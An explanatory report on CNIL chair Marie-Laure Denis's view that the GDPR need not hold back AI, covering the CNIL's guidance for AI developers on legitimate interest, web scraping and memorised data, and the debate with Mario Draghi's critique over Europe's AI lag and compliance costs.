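# Marie-Laure Denis on AI innovation and privacy protection

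## What does Marie-Laure Denis argue about AI and the GDPR?

Marie-Laure Denis is a French senior civil servant who has chaired the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's independent data protection authority, since February 2019. She came to the post from the boards of the French broadcasting and telecoms regulators and the sanctions committee of the energy regulator. In January 2024, after the law committees of both houses of Parliament had approved her, the President of the Republic reappointed her for five years, as CNIL (2024) announced. She does not run the authority alone. An 18-member college issues its opinions on draft laws and adopts its recommendations. Denis refers serious breaches to a separate sanctions committee, but she does not sit on it and does not set its fines, a point she made under oath at a hearing on 15 April 2026, which the Assemblée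 nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026) records. (The Assemblée nationale is the lower house of the French Parliament.)

Since 2023, Denis has argued in speeches and hearings that the GDPR is not an obstacle to AI, and that a regulator who explains the law well can help AI firms. Quotations from her are translated from French.

### The law she defends

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in application since May 2018, is the EU's law on personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a photograph or a phone's location history. Anyone who collects or uses such data needs one of six legal bases, of which consent is the best known. AI developers can hardly ask everyone whose words appear on the web for consent, so they tend to rely on legitimate interest. This basis permits processing without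 consent if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary and people's rights do not override that interest. The last condition requires weighing interests, and competent lawyers can disagree about the result.

People keep rights over their data whatever the legal basis for processing it. They can ask to see it and, in many cases, have it corrected or deleted, or object to its use. These rights also bind companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Each member state has its own data protection authority. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main European office takes the lead. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. The national authorities agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which can also overrule a lead authority. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de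 sa nomination*, her written answers to deputies before her reappointment, Denis (2024) says the EDPB had issued 11 binding decisions by January 2024. Neither she nor the CNIL can therefore decide alone how the GDPR applies to AI across Europe.

Training an AI model can fall under the GDPR because the text and images that developers use are full of personal data, even when the developer has no interest in any particular person. The law may also apply to the finished model, since guidance that the CNIL lists under January 2026 covers models that store personal data from their training. In *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l'Assemblée nationale*, Denis (2023) used ChatGPT as an example and told deputies that an investigator has to look at three levels. In the chat application, users should know what happens to what they type and be able to object to further use. In the training database,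 people should be able to see, correct and delete their data, even if the developer took it from the open web. The underlying model is the hardest level. She said that correcting data inside a trained model is technically impossible because it would mean retraining the whole model, so developers would have to turn to other solutions, such as add-on modules that correct the model's errors.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, sorts systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and much lighter ones for the rest. It has applied in stages since February 2025 and adds to the GDPR without replacing it, so an AI system that processes personal data has to comply with both.

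### Her four claims

Denis argues that the GDPR can adapt as technology changes because it names no technology. She told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that it is "technologically neutral". In September 2023 she had similarly argued that today's AI is the latest generation of data-processing algorithms, and that the CNIL has regulated data processing since 1978. In *IA et mégadonnées*, a speech on medical AI at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, Denis (2023) granted that AI consumes "infinitely more" data than the technologies lawmakers had in mind when they framed the principles. She still considered the principles valid. Her example of the uncorrectable model shows what adaptation can involve. The right to correction still exists on paper, but a regulator has to decide whether a corrective module is a good enough substitute. The GDPR's neutrality means that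 it covers AI, but regulators still have many such decisions to make.

In her Conseil d'État speech, Denis complained that "supposed obstacles linked to the GDPR" too often slow projects down. She said that some of these obstacles are imaginary and that real difficulties often have a solution. On this view, much of the problem is doubt, which a regulator can remove by stating in advance what it will accept. She pointed to a standard that the CNIL adopted in October 2021 for health data warehouses, the large collections of patient records on which medical AI research depends. An institution that follows the standard can set up its warehouse by declaring that it complies, without waiting for authorisation. The CNIL has since written recommendations on AI and given selected projects tailored advice. In her written answers of January 2024, Denis asked for fewer referrals of minor government decrees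 so that the college would have more time for guidelines that give organisations legal certainty.

Denis did not say how many projects were stopped by imaginary obstacles, and it would be hard to count them. She also described a real obstacle in the same speech. French law still requires a declaration or an authorisation before many uses of health data, which researchers and companies can find constraining. "I know it, I do not deny it," Denis said, and then defended the system.

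Denis's argument about trust concerns the public more than firms. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025) records her saying at a hearing on 17 December 2025 that part of the French public distrusts AI, and that some people use it at work while worrying about their jobs or their privacy. She argued that the best way to get AI deployed is to remove these fears "through suitable regulation", with the CNIL as a trusted third party. The reasoning is that people accept a system more readily if somebody independent has checked it, and otherwise avoid it or work around it. Denis applied the same logic to online age checks, saying that users will get round them if they do not respect privacy. Other regulators share this view. The CNIL's *Responsible innovation and the protection of minors* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the data protection authorities of the G7 countries jointly called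 people's confidence in their data rights essential for the adoption of innovations.

Denis's best example comes from the pandemic, when France quickly built the TousAntiCovid app and a health pass with the GDPR in force. The CNIL carried out about fifty inspections of these tools. Denis believes that data protection was a decisive factor in the public's trust and so in the tools' effectiveness. The episode shows that France could carry out urgent national projects under the GDPR. It is weaker evidence that data protection won the public's trust, because for a time people needed the pass to enter a café or board a long-distance train, whatever they thought of its privacy.

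Denis's own figures on AI also weaken the trust argument, since distrust has plainly not kept people away from chatbots. She told deputies in 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok. In December 2025 she said 80% of French pupils and 20% of teachers used AI. The argument is more convincing for systems that institutions apply to people who did not choose them, where a loss of trust can end a whole programme. One example, which she raised at the 2023 hearing, is the biased algorithms behind a Dutch scandal over supposed benefit fraud.

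Denis argued most fully that privacy can be a competitive advantage when she spoke to an Assemblée nationale committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence in April 2026. She said the ability to protect data is becoming something that sets a company apart, like price or quality of service. A firm that takes privacy seriously gets better access to tenders, she said, and potential acquirers value it when they examine the company. Complying also makes a firm find out what data it holds and delete what it does not need. She conceded that compliance has real costs and that the advantage does not exist in every sector.

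Another of her remarks that afternoon weakens the case that data protection is a competitive advantage. The CNIL had asked several European companies and public bodies whether their customers worried about depending on foreign technology. They did, but mainly because a service might disappear overnight. They worried less about what foreign suppliers might do with the data, which Denis called regrettable. If customers give data protection such low priority, few are likely to pay extra for it yet, so the competitive advantage is partly a forecast. Denis more or less said this herself when she predicted that trust would weigh heavily in the growth of the digital economy over the coming years.

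### How the argument changed between 2023 and 2026

In February 2023, Denis told the Conseil d'État that protecting personal data does not handicap medical research or innovation, and she has made similar points ever since. In September she described three tasks to the deputies: understanding AI systems, supporting the people who build them, and auditing the results. She did not expect the AI Act, then still a draft, to apply before 2025. Until then, firms and citizens had the GDPR to go by, and they needed concrete answers from the CNIL.

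In her written answers of January 2024, Denis put more emphasis on flexibility and the CNIL's own role. She wrote that regulating AI requires a legal framework flexible enough to adapt to change. She did not yet know what role the CNIL would have under the AI Act, and described with interest the Dutch arrangement, in which a separate department within the data protection authority coordinates the oversight of algorithms. She also wanted to extend the CNIL's approach to advertising cookies, which she summed up as "consult, clarify, check", to other technologies. With cookies, the CNIL had issued guidelines, allowed time to adapt, then carried out inspections and imposed fines, so firms can expect inspections as well as the clarity Denis promises.

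In December 2025, a month after the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, a deputy asked Denis how France could be sure that regulation would let its AI sector grow. Denis rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She told the Assemblée nationale that the CNIL's philosophy is to support innovation with the necessary safeguards, not to slow it down. Four months later, she also defended the GDPR on grounds of sovereignty, telling the committee on digital dependence that it lets Europe impose its own standards on foreign companies that serve Europeans.

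In her foreword to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (May 2026), Denis writes that practical guidance on the GDPR will continue but "is no longer sufficient". She calls 2025 a pivotal year because the government gave the CNIL four roles in AI, subject to Parliament's confirmation. It remains the data protection authority for algorithms that use personal data. It will check that nobody uses the AI systems that the AI Act bans, and it can raise the alarm when AI threatens fundamental rights. It will also be the market surveillance authority for many high-risk systems, including those in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement. Market surveillance means supervising products, as other regulators do with toys or medicines. Denis admits that this work is new to her staff, and the CNIL's AI department has six people.

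The foreword also reports that the heads of Europe's data protection authorities met in Helsinki in July 2025 and promised to make GDPR compliance easier, above all for small and medium-sized organisations. This commitment marks the biggest change in substance. In early 2023 Denis had emphasised obstacles that were mainly perceived, but by 2025 she and her counterparts accepted that compliance itself was too hard for many organisations.

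Denis has consistently paired advice with inspection. She asked for more staff in September 2023 and again in April 2026, when she said that the CNIL had three to four times fewer staff than its British and German counterparts. Staffing matters to her argument because, if doubt is what holds firms back, someone has to answer their questions. In 2025, the CNIL's 303 staff dealt with 1,351 requests for advice and more than 18,000 complaints.

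In June 2026 Denis represented the CNIL at a meeting of the G7 authorities in Paris. The authorities adopted a declaration on age checks that preserve privacy, according to the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026). The following month the CNIL and France's Council for AI and Digital Technology published a note on the risks AI agents pose to personal data. Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties and Council for AI* (2026) summarises the note, which is a statement by the two institutions, not by Denis.

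### Where she sets limits

Denis does not want every use of AI to succeed. In *Colloque Privacy Symposium 2024, Venise, Italie*, Denis (2024) described data protection as the soil in which other freedoms grow, such as the freedom to vote, move about in public and speak online. On this view, the economic benefits of privacy are welcome, but the law would be worth having without them.

Her firmest remarks concern algorithmic video surveillance, or augmented cameras, which uses software to spot particular events in live footage. A French law allowed a trial around the 2024 Paris Olympics for eight defined uses. The law ruled out biometric data and automatic decisions, so a human always had to assess what the software flagged. In Venice, Denis said that such surveillance considerably reduces people's anonymity in public space, and she called for red lines, such as never using these cameras to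 score people.

She went further in December 2025, when deputies were debating whether to extend the experiment. She told the Assemblée nationale that the technology is not harmless even without facial recognition. Ordinary video surveillance is limited by how many people are watching the screens. Software removes that limit by monitoring everything, all day and in real time, which comes close to making it a different kind of surveillance. She also questioned how well it works, citing false-positive rates of 50 to 70% for detecting weapons or a person falling, and better results for vehicles going the wrong way or people entering a forbidden zone. Better software could fix the errors, but the surveillance would still be constant, and accurate cameras would probably spread faster.

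Denis did not ask for a ban on software that analyses camera footage. Measuring the density of a crowd troubles her less than identifying individuals, and the CNIL's inspections during and after the Games found no breach of the law. The CNIL had also advised the software's suppliers, at Parliament's request. Paul Molac, one of the deputies at the hearing, objected that people cannot exercise the GDPR's right to object against a camera that analyses everyone in the street. Denis argues, as the CNIL has since 2019, that Parliament has to set the limits and safeguards. She said that if the government proposes general use of the software in the control rooms from which cities monitor their cameras, the CNIL will examine whether that is necessary and proportionate.

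## How does the CNIL try to give AI firms legal certainty?

Denis promises AI firms that they can find out in advance what the CNIL will accept. The CNIL set up an AI department in January 2023 and launched an AI action plan that May. It also met the main French AI companies, laboratories and public bodies, and reported that all of them wanted legal certainty. Some feared that the GDPR would hinder or even prevent AI research, because anyone who uses personal data has to define a purpose beforehand, collect only the data needed for it and delete the data afterwards.

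The CNIL has responded mainly by publishing 13 how-to sheets for developers, along with a summary and a checklist. It consulted the public on drafts and released the final versions in stages, starting in April 2024. Sheets on informing people and handling their requests followed in February 2025, on legitimate interest and web scraping in June, and on security, data labelling and the legal status of trained models in July. All the sheets cover the development of AI systems. The CNIL left guidance on using finished systems for later, although far more firms use AI than build it.

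### Answers to the hardest questions

A company training a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything customers will do with the model, so it struggles to state a purpose in advance. According to the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), which summarises the sheets, the company can describe the type of system, such as a large language model, and what the system will technically be able to do. "The development and improvement of an AI system" is too vague. Researchers may start with a less precise purpose and refine it as the project goes on.

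The data minimisation rule, which bars firms from collecting unnecessary data, still allows very large training sets. The developer has to select and clean the data, and prefer the technique that gets a similar result with the least personal data. The CNIL adds that firms should not use deep learning by default, but this is little help to firms building language models because they have no serious alternative. In February 2025 the CNIL (2025) also accepted long retention periods for training data if the developer can justify them and keeps the data secure.

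The rules on reusing a public dataset come closest to a guarantee. The firm should check that:

- the dataset's description gives its source;
- the dataset does not plainly stem from a crime, and no authority has penalised its makers and had it taken down;
- its makers documented how they collected the data, so that there is no glaring doubt about its legality;
- it contains no sensitive data, such as health records, or the firm has made extra checks.

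The CNIL considers these four checks generally sufficient and does not expect the firm to investigate whether the publisher complied with every part of the GDPR. The outcome is less predictable when a firm reuses its own customers' data. Unless it told customers beforehand that it would use their data to train AI, or has their consent, the firm must judge whether that use is compatible with the reason it collected the data.

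Developers must normally inform each person whose data they use. Where that would take disproportionate effort, as it often does with scraped data, a notice on the developer's website is enough. A developer that scraped a few sites generally has to name them, while one that scraped a great many may list categories and the main examples. The CNIL recommends leaving some time between the notice and the training, because people find it harder to exercise their rights once the model exists.

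Correction and erasure are the most awkward of those rights. By default, the CNIL now expects developers who still hold the training data to retrain the model, which Denis treated as out of the question in 2023. They can deal with many requests at once and take up to three months. A developer may put filters around the model instead if it can show that retraining would be disproportionate and that the filters work. Cost or technical impossibility will sometimes justify refusing a request. The CNIL does not say how expensive retraining must be to count as disproportionate, which is the main thing a developer of large models needs to know.

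A developer has these duties towards the model itself only if the model contains personal data. The CNIL, citing an EDPB opinion of December 2024, treats most models trained on personal data as subject to the GDPR, because they can memorise some of that data. A developer who thinks a model is anonymous has to assess whether someone could extract personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The developer has more reason to test the model with simulated attacks if the training data contain rare or repeated items, if the model is large relative to its training data, or if attacks on similar models have succeeded. A developer whose model is not anonymous can still restrict access to it and filter its outputs. If the resulting system withstands attack, using it may fall outside the GDPR even though the model does not.

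Small firms may lack the skill to run these tests. In June 2025, the CNIL and three partners, including the French cybersecurity agency, launched a project called PANAME to write software for the tests. In its annual report of May 2026, the CNIL still described the software as forthcoming.

### A startup trains a model on forum posts

Suppose a French startup wants to copy posts from public web forums, train a language model on them and sell access to the model. It has no contact with the people who wrote the posts, so it relies on legitimate interest. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system* (2026) explains how the startup should apply the three-part test for this legal basis.

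The startup first has to name an interest that is lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. Making money qualifies, a point the CNIL added to the final text after companies asked it to be more explicit, citing a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Some AI companies also wanted "developing a general-purpose model" to count as an interest in itself, while researchers and civil society groups called it too vague, according to the CNIL's summary of the consultation, *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). The CNIL decided that developers must at least say whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for their own use or for others. The startup would do better to name a more specific interest, such as developing "a French-language writing assistant for businesses", because a precise interest counts for more later in the test.

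Next, the startup must show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach its goal. It might argue that forums contain everyday French that books lack. It would have more trouble explaining why it needs usernames, or why synthetic text could not replace some of the posts. The CNIL sets no limit on the number of posts.

The third step is to weigh the benefits against the effects on the people who wrote the posts. An interest that benefits only the company counts for less than one that society shares. As for the effects, the model might repeat someone's post word for word or produce false claims about a real person. People may also censor themselves if they think companies collect everything they write online.

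Much depends on what forum users could reasonably expect. Many respondents to the consultation said that nobody could have foreseen AI training before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though one said that people now can. The CNIL chose to judge each case by how public the post is, what kind of site it appeared on and what restrictions the site imposes. An open forum therefore helps the startup, while private messages would not. In one of the CNIL's examples, an online coaching service would need consent to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations. But the CNIL gives no cut-off date, so the startup cannot be sure about a post from 2010.

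The CNIL also sets some fixed requirements for web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The startup must decide beforehand what kinds of data it wants, filter out the rest and delete anything irrelevant that gets through. If filters cannot reliably catch sensitive data or data about children, it must exclude the kinds of site that contain such data, such as health forums and forums for teenagers. It must also avoid sites that block scrapers with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, or with robots.txt, a file listing the pages such visitors should leave alone. Several respondents had argued that the CNIL could demand only a few exclusions in advance, such as sites with a robots.txt file. The CNIL made that exclusion mandatory and kept the filtering requirement.

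Other safeguards are formally optional. The startup could replace usernames with codes right after collecting the data, or let people opt out before training without giving a reason. The GDPR's ordinary right to object depends on a person's situation, and some respondents complained that an unconditional opt-out goes beyond the law. The CNIL replied that no such measure is compulsory in itself, but that a developer may need it to pass the balancing test. The startup could therefore leave out an optional safeguard and learn during an inspection that the safeguard was needed.

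People can opt out of scraping only if they know about it, and they usually don't. To help with this, the CNIL (2024) proposed a voluntary central register of scraping. Robots.txt does not let people who post on a forum opt out, because the forum's owner controls the file. In June 2026, the CNIL's research lab called the existing methods of opposing scrapers fallible and unsuited to personal data (*S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs*, 2026).

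The startup would probably pass if it did all this. One of the CNIL's examples is an organisation that trains a text model only on material whose authors plainly made it public, leaves out protected works, limits memorisation and publishes its sources. The CNIL says the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" in that case. A developer that scraped images indiscriminately and without safeguards, for "the provision of new services", would be unlikely to pass.

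Even a careful startup would still be unsure whether it may scrape forums that forbid scraping only in their terms of use. In one passage of its summary, the CNIL counts terms of use among the restrictions that put scraping outside people's reasonable expectations, but in another it lists respecting them as an additional safeguard that developers "may" adopt. One respondent said that developers have no practical way to detect such clauses across the web. Copyright is a further risk, which the CNIL says is outside its authority.

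The largest legal risk is sensitive data, which the GDPR forbids firms to process unless an exception applies. Even a gardening forum will contain posts about illness or religion. The CNIL relies on a 2019 Court of Justice judgment about search engines. If the startup does not target sensitive data and greatly limits the risk of collecting any, its obligations extend only as far as its responsibilities and capabilities, though it must delete such data once it notices them. Several respondents objected that the Court had relied on the special role of search engines in informing the public, and that other European authorities read the judgment differently. The CNIL kept its interpretation, which may be right, but the startup would be relying on an argument that, as those respondents noted, had previously been applied to scraping only by search engines.

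### Help for individual firms

The CNIL also advises a few organisations directly. In 2024 its sandbox for AI in public services helped France Travail, the public employment agency, with a personalised advice service, and took on projects from Nantes Métropole, a local authority, and RATP, the Paris transport operator. The CNIL's staff worked with them on questions such as how much a human must contribute to a decision for it not to count as automated. The sandbox did not exempt any of them from the law. In April 2025 the CNIL published a summary of its advice so that others could use it. The annual report gives no results for the three services.

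The 2024–2025 sandbox is about services for older people. The CNIL selected three companies:

- O₂ wants to secure the data that care organisations exchange and to spot signs of frailty.
- OSO-AI makes software that listens for worrying sounds and alerts carers.
- Neural Vision is developing an app that warns families when a parent may be in danger.

The CNIL is also advising three other projects, Cdiet, Diwall and Sonaid. In May 2026 it had yet to publish the lessons.

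In 2023, the CNIL began a separate programme, called enhanced support, with three fast-growing companies, one of which supplies AI datasets and models. This programme and the two sandboxes together cover twelve firms or projects. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the December 2025 hearing, Denis named two more companies that the CNIL has supported, neither of them a startup: Docaposte, the digital arm of the French post office, and the lottery operator Française des Jeux.

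Anyone can use the CNIL's tool to trace how open-source AI models are related. Developers can download, modify and republish these models, so if one has memorised someone's data, models derived from it may have too. The person then needs to know whom to ask for erasure. The CNIL released an experimental version of the tool in December 2025 and added an English version and automatic data updates in August 2026. Developers of the models that someone finds with the tool still have to deal with the data.

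Most organisations that contact the CNIL get an answer to a question rather than months of support. Denis gave deputies two-year totals in December 2025, and the annual report later gave figures for all of 2025. Both sets of figures cover all the CNIL's work, not only AI.

| | 2024 and 2025, as Denis reported in December 2025 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice answered | 2,679 | 1,351 |
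| Inspections | 628 | 323 |
| Formal notices to comply | 305 | 143 |
| Sanctions | 148 | 83 |
| Fines | more than €535 million | €486.8 million |

The final figures for both years bring the total to 170 sanctions and about €542 million in fines. These sums are a poor measure of the risk to AI developers. Two fines over advertising, €325 million for Google and €150 million for the online retailer Shein, make up almost 98% of the amount fined in 2025. Of the 83 sanctions that year, 67 came through a simplified procedure that caps fines at €20,000.

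### How much certainty does this give?

The CNIL's recommendations are not binding law. They give firms some protection from the CNIL, which would find it awkward to punish a firm for following them, but less protection in court. Respondents to the consultation asked the CNIL to separate legal obligations from recommendations and good practice. The CNIL reorganised the text, but firms must still judge which of the optional measures their case requires.

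French courts are probably the smaller worry. In 2025 the Conseil d'État ruled on 80 challenges to the CNIL and upheld its position in 97.5% of them. But few of these cases tested its guidance. Of the 89 new challenges that year, 53 came from people whose complaints the CNIL had closed, and only six concerned decisions of the college, which adopts the recommendations.

How regulators will apply the rules in the rest of Europe is harder to predict. The CNIL would take the lead on a startup based in France, but the EDPB can overrule it, and the Court of Justice has final authority over what the GDPR means. When respondents asked for consistent rules across Europe, the CNIL pointed to guidelines on scraping for AI training that the EDPB was then drafting. If the final guidelines are stricter than the CNIL's advice, French developers will have built their training sets on outdated advice.

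The CNIL has called for a specific law on scraping, as it recalls in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), and says its recommendations apply for now, in the absence of one. The European Commission has since proposed adding a rule on AI training to the GDPR. Unlike guidance, such a rule would bind courts.

There are also gaps that the CNIL had meant to fill. In July 2025 the CNIL (2025) promised to release recommendations in the second half of the year, after public consultation, on who is responsible for what when one company builds on another's model. Many startups adapt existing models instead of training their own, so this question may matter more to them than the rules on scraping. The annual report lists seven consultations launched in 2025, on subjects from connected cars to social housing, but none on this question.

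Staff shortages limit how much faster the CNIL can work. It is far smaller than its British and German counterparts. The six posts it gained in 2025 went to complaints, enforcement, communications and similar work, and none went to the AI department. It received no new posts for 2026.

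## Does data protection law hold European AI back?

The GDPR probably burdens European AI firms, especially small ones, but it cannot explain most of Europe's lag behind the United States, and even its critics rarely claim that it does. Its most influential critic is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In September 2023, the European Commission asked him for his personal view of how Europe could compete.

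### Draghi's case against the GDPR

A year later, Draghi reported in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that American developers had built 73% of the world's foundation models since 2017 and Chinese developers 15%. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Only 11% of EU companies were using AI.

Draghi partly blames limits on storing and processing data, which he says are expensive to follow and make it hard to assemble large datasets for training. American companies build such datasets privately, and the Chinese state can pool data centrally. A European firm that wants data from several countries has to deal with several authorities and sometimes several sets of rules. The GDPR applies directly in all 27 member states, but it leaves some choices to national parliaments, which may add requirements of their own, a practice known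 as gold-plating. Draghi gives medicine as an example. The GDPR lets countries open patient data to researchers, but they have used this option so unevenly that drug companies cannot use much of Europe's electronic health data.

Enforcement also varies between countries. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while people in France could still use it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while more people there used tools to bypass the block. The study is one of the few direct measurements of how a GDPR decision affected AI users, but it doesn't measure the effect on firms that build models.

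Draghi's report also warns that the GDPR and the AI Act overlap and may contradict each other, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes. For example, the AI Act requires a company that sells hiring software to look for bias. This is easiest with data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids firms to use. The AI Act contains an exception for this purpose, but the exception has its own conditions, so the company's lawyers have to read both laws together.

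As a result, Draghi argues, only larger companies can afford to comply, and these are often from outside the EU. If he is right, the law partly protects American platforms from European competitors, although many Europeans hoped it would restrain those platforms.

In a September 2025 speech reported by Euronews (2025), Draghi took a sharper tone and called for "a radical simplification of GDPR". He said that uncertainty about using public web data to train AI was causing costly delays, and that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with their American peers.

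Draghi wants to reform the law, whose ambitions he calls "commendable", rather than repeal it. His report recommends simplifying the rules, particularly for small firms, applying them uniformly across the member states and removing overlaps with the AI Act. It also recommends reviewing the main AI rules about every three years and coordinating national sandboxes. Denis could accept much of this, since she and her European counterparts promised in 2025 to make compliance easier. But Draghi writes that Europe faces an "unavoidable" trade-off between stronger safeguards laid down in advance and lighter rules that favour investment, while Denis argues that safeguards create the trust on which AI's success depends. Reforms followed his report, and by mid-June 2026 the EU's institutions had agreed on changes to the AI Act but were still negotiating those to data law, according to Renaissance Numérique's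 *Repenser le Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The GDPR and the AI Act take up a small part of Draghi's diagnosis, although ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) described them as the targets of his most pointed criticism when the report came out. He attributes America's strength in AI mostly to the size of its cloud companies and the supply of venture capital, and discusses the GDPR only after money and talent. Economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, likewise list compliance costs as one of several causes of Europe's digital lag, along with weak investment in start-ups.

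### Denis's argument about timing

Denis has answered these criticisms at two parliamentary hearings, without naming Draghi at either. In December 2025 she told the Assemblée nationale that regulation could not have caused Europe's lag in AI because most of it did not yet apply.

This was true of the AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. Even for the AI Act the argument is incomplete, because investors and founders plan years ahead and can react to a law before it applies. The argument fails as a defence of the GDPR, which by then had applied for seven and a half years, including the whole period in which companies built today's large language models.

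Denis could have made a better argument about timing from Draghi's own account of how Europe fell behind. He says the decline began in the mid-1990s, when Europe missed the first wave of internet companies. He finds that, excluding the technology sector, European productivity has grown roughly as fast as American productivity over the past twenty years. No EU company now worth more than €100 billion was started from scratch in the last fifty years. This weakness predates the GDPR, so the GDPR cannot have caused it, though it could have made recovery harder.

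Denis also gave the deputies an example of AI training that went ahead under the GDPR. Meta trains its AI on data from some of its services in Europe, but it informs users and offers them a form to object. According to Denis, regulators won these concessions in a tug-of-war with the company. So the law does not forbid training on Europeans' data at scale. But Meta already had the data, and it can afford a dispute with regulators. A start-up with ten employees has neither advantage, which is Draghi's complaint.

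Denis said she saw no risk, at this stage, of France adding its own requirements to the European rules on AI. In April 2026 she credited the GDPR with making data protection more uniform across the EU and noted that the EDPB had issued 68 sets of guidelines since 2018. Common guidelines help, but national differences remained five years after the GDPR began to apply, when Italy issued its order to OpenAI.

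### Is the shortage of money a separate problem?

In December 2025, Denis also pointed to venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young, risky companies in return for shares. She said Europe has only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% in the United States and 40% in China, so regulation is "probably not the only factor" to question.

Her figures are almost identical to those in Draghi's report and may well come from it. But they cover all venture capital, and his figures for AI alone are different.

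| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, as Denis gave it | 5% (Europe) | 50% | 40% |
| Venture capital funds raised, Draghi | 5% | 52% | 40% |
| Funding of leading AI start-ups, Draghi | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Venture capital invested in AI in 2023, Draghi | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |

Draghi's 5% also measures money that funds raise in the EU, which differs from the money EU start-ups receive because many of them turn to American investors. His three shares leave 3% for the rest of the world, which looks low given that it includes Britain, India and Israel.

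The bigger difficulty for Denis is that Draghi warns against treating scarce capital as the root of the problem. He argues that Europe has little venture capital partly because its start-ups cannot easily grow across a market split by national rules, and so have less use for large investments. Europeans founded 147 start-ups between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than a billion dollars, and 40 of these moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States. If regulation helps to split the market, the shortage of capital is partly an effect of regulation, and Denis cannot count it as a separate cause.

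In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to US deals, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. They later found a sharper drop where the investor and the start-up were in different countries, which fits the idea that an unfamiliar law deterred investors from abroad. In *Why GDPR Reform Isn’t Enough*, the Brussels think tank ECIPE similarly blames the GDPR for a significant drop in American data-related investment in Europe.

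The 2018 figures cover only the first few months under the GDPR, when nobody knew how regulators would apply it. Some investors may have delayed investing in Europe rather than given up on it. If others moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison counts each move twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. The figures also cover technology start-ups in general and date from four years before ChatGPT.

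The gap in venture capital also existed before the GDPR. According to ITIF (2025), an American think tank that used US government statistics, American companies received $43 billion more than EU companies in 2013. Over the decade to 2022, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in Europe and 0.7% in the United States. The gap grew considerably over that decade, so the GDPR may have contributed to it.

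A rough calculation can set an upper limit on how much of the gap the GDPR could explain. Together, the two falls that Jia, Jin and Wagman measured would cut the money going to EU start-ups by about half. If all of that loss was real, and if it was permanent, which they do not claim, undoing it would raise Europe's share of the world's venture capital from 5% to about 10%. That would be a great deal of money for European start-ups, but Europe's share would still be only a fifth of the American one. The calculation therefore supports Denis's cautious statement that regulation is not the only factor. Her flat denial that regulation caused the lag is harder to defend if it means that regulation contributed nothing.

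Draghi also names causes that have little to do with personal data. The EU lacks large pension funds, which supply much of the long-term money in American venture capital, and its financial rules limit what insurers and others can invest in innovation. It also produces fewer computing graduates than the United States, 203 a year per million inhabitants against 335, and many of the best leave for higher salaries abroad.

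### What compliance costs

In April 2026 the committee on digital dependence asked Denis what the GDPR costs firms and whether anyone could measure its benefits. Her answer, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, was much more conciliatory than her reply four months earlier. She said the costs are real but probably weigh less on larger organisations, and that some do not recur once an organisation has complied. She also acknowledged that researchers have generally studied the GDPR's costs more than its benefits.

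The evidence supports her on small firms. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that privacy rules have cut the profits of small technology companies by more than 15%. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) found a similar effect when they compared companies around the world with more and less exposure to the GDPR. Profits fell by about 8% on average in exposed companies and by nearly twice that in small technology companies, while the largest technology companies lost little or nothing.

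In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied the smallest businesses, following 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The economists argue that nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future hits. Using a model of how users choose apps, they estimated that consumers' long-run loss was about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

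This work relies heavily on comparing the store before and after May 2018, because developers sell their apps worldwide and there was no unaffected market to use as a comparison. Other changes in the store at the time could account for part of the fall. The implications for AI depend on the kind of firm. A small team that builds a service on someone else's model resembles an app developer, and having to spend a few thousand euros on legal advice can determine whether it launches. For a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model, the same advice is a minor expense.

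Denis's point that compliance costs are partly one-off is less convincing for AI. Writing a privacy policy or listing a company's databases is mostly one-off work. But an AI developer has to reconsider its legal basis, its filters and the risk of memorised data whenever it adds a dataset or trains a new model, and under the CNIL's guidance it may have to retrain a model when people ask for erasure. The CNIL's published guidance reduces the cost of working out what the law requires, but developers still have to pay for the work of complying.

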